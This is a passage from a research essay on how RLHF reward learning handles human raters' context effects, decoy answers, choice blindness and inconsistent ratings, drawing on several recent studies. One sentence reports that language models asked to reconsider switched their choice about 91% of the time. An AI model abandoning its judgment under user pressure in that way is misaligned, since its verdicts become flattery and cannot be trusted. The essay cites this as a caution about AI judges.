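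Xu and colleagues accept that assuming the independence of irrelevant alternatives does little harm in the usual procedure, where annotators see only two answers. The assumption causes problems when annotators choose from a longer list. Their main example has one concise answer from GPT-3.5 and three more informative ones from GPT-4. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer informative answers and pick among the three at random. Each informative answer then gets about 23% of the choices and the concise one gets 30%, so a Bradley-Terry model fitted to these choices gives the concise answer a reward that is higher by $\ln(30/23.3) \approx 0.25$. Fitted to the same annotators' choices between pairs, the model would give the informative answer a reward that is higher by 0.85. With this list, the learned ranking is wrong whenever the majority for informative answers is smaller than 75%.

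This is Debreu's bus problem with simulated annotators instead of bus riders. Long lists of answers can therefore cause a Bradley-Terry learner to infer the wrong rewards even if no decoy changes an individual's preferences.

### What CRCS would need

CRCS needs each answer described as a short list of attributes. With such descriptions, De Peuter and colleagues say, it could be applied directly. A developer might score answers for accuracy, length and clarity, but people disagree about such attributes in a way they don't about hotel prices. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of "helpful", which may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions. That would supply some attributes, but people's ratings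 on each dimension would also contain errors.

The networks also need a prior over the pairs of answers raters will see. A language model can write as many answers as developers want, so they can avoid the shortage of choice sets that probably hurt CRCS on cars. But the prior also represents what the rater expects to see, and answers change as the language model improves. A rater used to poor answers should draw different conclusions from a comparison than one used to good answers. The fixed size of the choice sets matters less, because most RLHF uses pairs.

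The largest gap is that CRCS has no account of how people read the answers they compare, as De Peuter and colleagues acknowledge. CRCS assumes the same calculation noise for every option and the same error rate for every attribute, but it is easier to see which of two answers is longer than to find the one with a false date. Xing notes that evaluators rely on features that are easy to check, such as fluency, length, format and confidence.

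A fuller model could give each attribute its own error rate and let the rater decide how much to read. If longer answers tended to be more accurate, a rater who cared only about accuracy would sensibly use length as a clue when accuracy was hard to check. The learner could then avoid wrongly inferring that the rater values length itself. De Peuter and colleagues leave such an extension to future work.

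### Decoys among AI answers

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a decoy or compromise answer changes people's choices between two AI outputs. The closest human evidence concerns web search. *The Decoy Dilemma in Online Medical Information Evaluation* (2024) reports decoy effects when people and language models judge the credibility of medical search results. *Decoy Effect In Search Interaction* (2024) analyses search records, including 166 sessions on six topics. On easier tasks, users were more likely to click on a document that had a decoy, spent more time on it and rated it more useful. The decoys weren't assigned at random, so documents with decoys may have differed in other ways.

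*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) ran a controlled test, but on an AI model called Jev, which picked labels for short requests. Adding a label similar to the wrong answer raised the log odds of the right answer over the wrong one by about 0.1. This is a similarity effect, and the results rejected the attraction effect. The test provides no evidence about human raters and little about dominated answers, because a label that resembles another isn't necessarily a worse version of it.

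A simple way to test for the attraction effect directly would be to show people the same two answers with a third that copies one of them but adds an obvious mistake, choosing at random which answer to copy. To test for the compromise effect, the third answer could be much longer or much shorter than the other two. If half of people would choose an answer without its decoy, a comparison with about 480 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of nine percentage points in that share, the average effect in Huber and colleagues' experiment. The effect may well be smaller for text, since Frederick and colleagues found no attraction effect when people had to judge an attribute instead of reading a number.

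### Giving less weight to suspect choices

Developers could instead keep the Bradley-Terry model and trust some choices less than others. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give every comparison its own value of $\beta$, the number that sets how closely choices follow utility. A language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability $D$ that the annotator's choice reflects a cognitive bias. Then

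$$\beta = \sigma\big(k(\theta - D)\big),$$

where $\theta$ is the value of $D$ at which $\beta$ falls to one half, and $k$ sets how sharply it falls.

With $\theta = 0.5$ and $k = 10$, a choice with $D = 0.2$ gets a $\beta$ of 0.95 and a choice with $D = 0.8$ gets 0.05. Suppose three annotators choose an appealing wrong answer and one chooses the correct answer. A standard learner gives the wrong answer a reward that is higher by $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$. If the judge assigns a $D$ of 0.8 to the three wrong choices and 0.2 to the correct one, the best fit gives the correct answer a reward that is higher by about 2.6, so the judge's scores in effect override the majority.

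Horter and colleagues tested this on questions designed to trigger known biases, each with a correct answer. They simulated annotators who favoured the biased answer in three out of four choices. The language model answered correctly 42.4% of the time before training, about 2% of the time after training with a fixed $\beta$, and 67.6% of the time after training with the variable $\beta$.

The gains depended heavily on how well the judge recognised each kind of bias. For the 21 kinds that the judge recognised with more than 85% accuracy, the model's accuracy was over 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed $\beta$. For the four kinds on which the judge was below 55%, it was at most one point higher. Horter and colleagues compared their method with fixed and random values of $\beta$, but not with a model trained on the judge's verdicts alone, so we can't tell whether the annotators' choices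 added anything. They also acknowledge that letting a language model decide which choices to believe risks paternalism.

When a question includes a decoy, this method discards the evidence, whereas CRCS tries to correct it. In the Paris and London example, a learner that ignored the question with the decoy would estimate a gap of 0.85 from the other question. Ignoring such questions works if the learner can identify the ones without decoys and has enough of them.

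### Changing what people are asked

Researchers can also change how people choose, so that the choices fit the model the learner assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried this with a simple delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Participants learned to drive a vehicle around a grid, losing a point for each move and gaining one for each coin and 50 for reaching the goal. They then compared pairs of short paths.

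People can reasonably compare paths by the points collected along each one (its partial return) or by how far its moves fall short of the best possible ones (its regret). A path that collects coins may have more points so far than one that heads for the goal, even though heading for the goal is the better decision. The researchers tried to push people towards one method or the other. The table shows whether people's choices moved towards the intended method, compared with a control group.

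| Intervention | People per group | Towards partial return | Towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the relevant number for each path | 39 to 43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Train people to calculate it | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Train them, then switch to a new game | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No |
| Reword the question | 9 | Yes (p < 0.05) | Slightly, possibly by chance |

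The control question was "Which path do you prefer?" The other two were "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Because the researchers had taught everyone the points system, they could check the inferred rewards against it. With most interventions, the inferred rewards more often produced near-optimal driving. The exception was training people to use partial return in the same game, which made the inferred rewards worse even though people's choices fitted the model better.

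The evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest because the tests compare individual choices, and the 50 choices each person made in the training experiment are not independent. Wording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with random teleportation, a question meant to encourage one way of comparing paths significantly shifted choices towards a different one.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also note that the differences between their models largely disappear when people compare single answers from a language model. The experiments therefore don't show which wording would suit RLHF, but they do show that an interface can change people's choices while the rewards stay fixed. Decoys have the same effect in the theory behind CRCS.

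If decoys are the only concern, the easiest remedy is to show two answers at a time, as most RLHF already does. A detailed model of the rater would be more useful for problems that remain when raters compare only two answers, such as mistakes that take effort to find. Rewording the question could also help with those problems, but it may change what people report. For example, a rater who is asked which answer is more accurate no longer reveals how they weigh accuracy against clarity.

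### Raters who don't notice a swapped choice

All these remedies assume that raters have preferences to recover. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, questions this with an experiment on choice blindness, people's failure to notice that someone has replaced their choice. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of short AI answers from a public dataset used for RLHF. After some choices, they had to explain their decision on a page that showed only the chosen answer. Four times per person, Wu secretly replaced it with the rejected answer, shown under the words "You selected this response as the better one."

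People objected in only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 never objected. Language models, followed by manual checks, sorted the explanations by which answer they described:

| Explanation | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| Objected to the swap | 9% |
| Described the answer they had originally chosen | 34.5% |
| Described the swapped answer | 21% |
| Too vague to tell | 35.5% |

People who didn't object to a swap may still have had a preference. More than a third of the explanations fitted the original choice, which suggests that participants still had some memory of it. Nine participants never objected but described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. Others may have forgotten an answer they had read only once, since the page didn't show the two answers side by side. The swap also came after the choice, so ordinary RLHF would already have recorded the original choice.

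The 21% of explanations that described the swapped answer are harder to dismiss, because people gave reasons for an answer they had rejected moments before. But the experiment tests memory and explanation more directly than preference. Wu didn't ask people to compare the same pair again, and lists this as future work. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, but different people can disagree even if each has stable preferences.

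Wu also trained reward models on labels with deliberate errors. Reversing 16% of the labels at random halved the average score difference between chosen and rejected answers in a small model, while the same drop in a larger model took 33%. Reversing 30% of the labels did far more damage when the errors were in close pairs than in clear ones. Decoys also influence close choices most, so their effect on a reward model could be larger than one would expect from the number of choices they change.

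Using language models as raters wouldn't avoid the problem. When a user disagreed with a model's choice and asked it to reconsider, the typical model in Wu's tests changed its choice about 91% of the time. This is also a reason to be cautious about the judge in Horter and colleagues' method, although their judge faced no such pressure.

### The objection that there is nothing to recover

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many ratings don't reflect genuine preferences. They distinguish non-attitudes, where someone answers without having an opinion, from constructed preferences, which people put together on the spot from whatever seems relevant. They distinguish both from measurement artifacts, such as answers from people who misread the task.

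In PRISM, a dataset in which people score AI answers, researchers compared 683 pairs of ratings, each pair given by one person to nearly identical exchanges. In 20% of the pairs, the ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful prompts are, someone gave 100 to one request for help in sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a reworded version.

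Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 inconsistencies in ratings of identical exchanges and classified 57% as non-attitudes and 32% as constructed preferences. These percentages cover only the inconsistent cases, while most pairs of ratings in PRISM were within 15 points of each other. The classification also depends on the researchers' judgment about which exchanges give people a reason to have an opinion.

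In PluriHarms, removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Less consistent raters gave lower harm scores, which Ghafouri and colleagues interpret as a bias towards permissiveness. Random answers could produce the same pattern if most prompts deserve high scores, because the scale stops at 100 and errors therefore mostly pull high scores down.

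*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) raises the deeper objection that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and that some values can't be measured on a common scale. Someone choosing between a poor country with political freedom and a rich one without it may prefer neither, without finding them equally good. A utility function can't represent this, even with a precise model of the person's perception, because it must rank one option higher or rate the two equal.

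### Stable values seen through noise

De Peuter and colleagues answer an older version of this objection by pointing out that context effects can come from stable preferences and noisy perception. Inconsistent choices between the same two answers can have the same explanation. Suppose a rater values one answer above another by half the standard deviation of their calculation noise, and makes no attribute comparisons. They would choose the answer they value more about 64% of the time, so they would make the same choice on two occasions only 54% of the time, even though their values stayed the same.

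The two sides agree on more than this exchange suggests. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend computational rationality, which they call resource rationality, for modeling how people choose, but they object to using a single utility function for everything people value. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks the same answer in 75% of contexts may have a weak but real preference, and that many comparisons with a clear difference in quality reflect stable preferences. They object to treating every inconsistency as noise around a hidden value. If the noise were large enough to explain scores of 10 and 100 for the same greeting, there would be little to learn from either score.

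Repeated choices could help separate the explanations. If noise is the cause, it should average out, and the rater in the example would have about a 92% chance of choosing the better answer on most of 25 occasions. The occasions would have to be far enough apart that people didn't repeat answers they remembered.

Rewording gives a stronger test. If a rater's long-run choice rates differ between two wordings with the same meaning, one set of utility weights with constant noise can't explain both. The rater's values could still be stable if the wording only affects which attributes the rater notices. In that case, pointing out the relevant facts should bring the rates together. If the rates still differ when the rater clearly understands both versions, the wording more likely shapes the preference itself.

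A persistent even split could mean that the answers are equally good, that the rater has no opinion, or that the rater can't weigh the values involved. To test for a tie, researchers could slightly improve one answer, after checking that the rater reliably prefers the improved version to the original. If the two original answers were equally good, the improvement should lead the rater to favor that answer, so a simple tie is unlikely if the split stays even.

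The swap experiment could become a similar test if researchers later showed people the same pair again. Wu cites earlier studies in which people who had accepted a swapped photograph of a face made later choices consistent with the false one. The swap may have created a preference, but a rational person who is unsure which option is better should also treat a supposed earlier choice as a clue. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could tell people about the swap before asking again. A belief based on the false clue should then disappear, while a new preference might remain.
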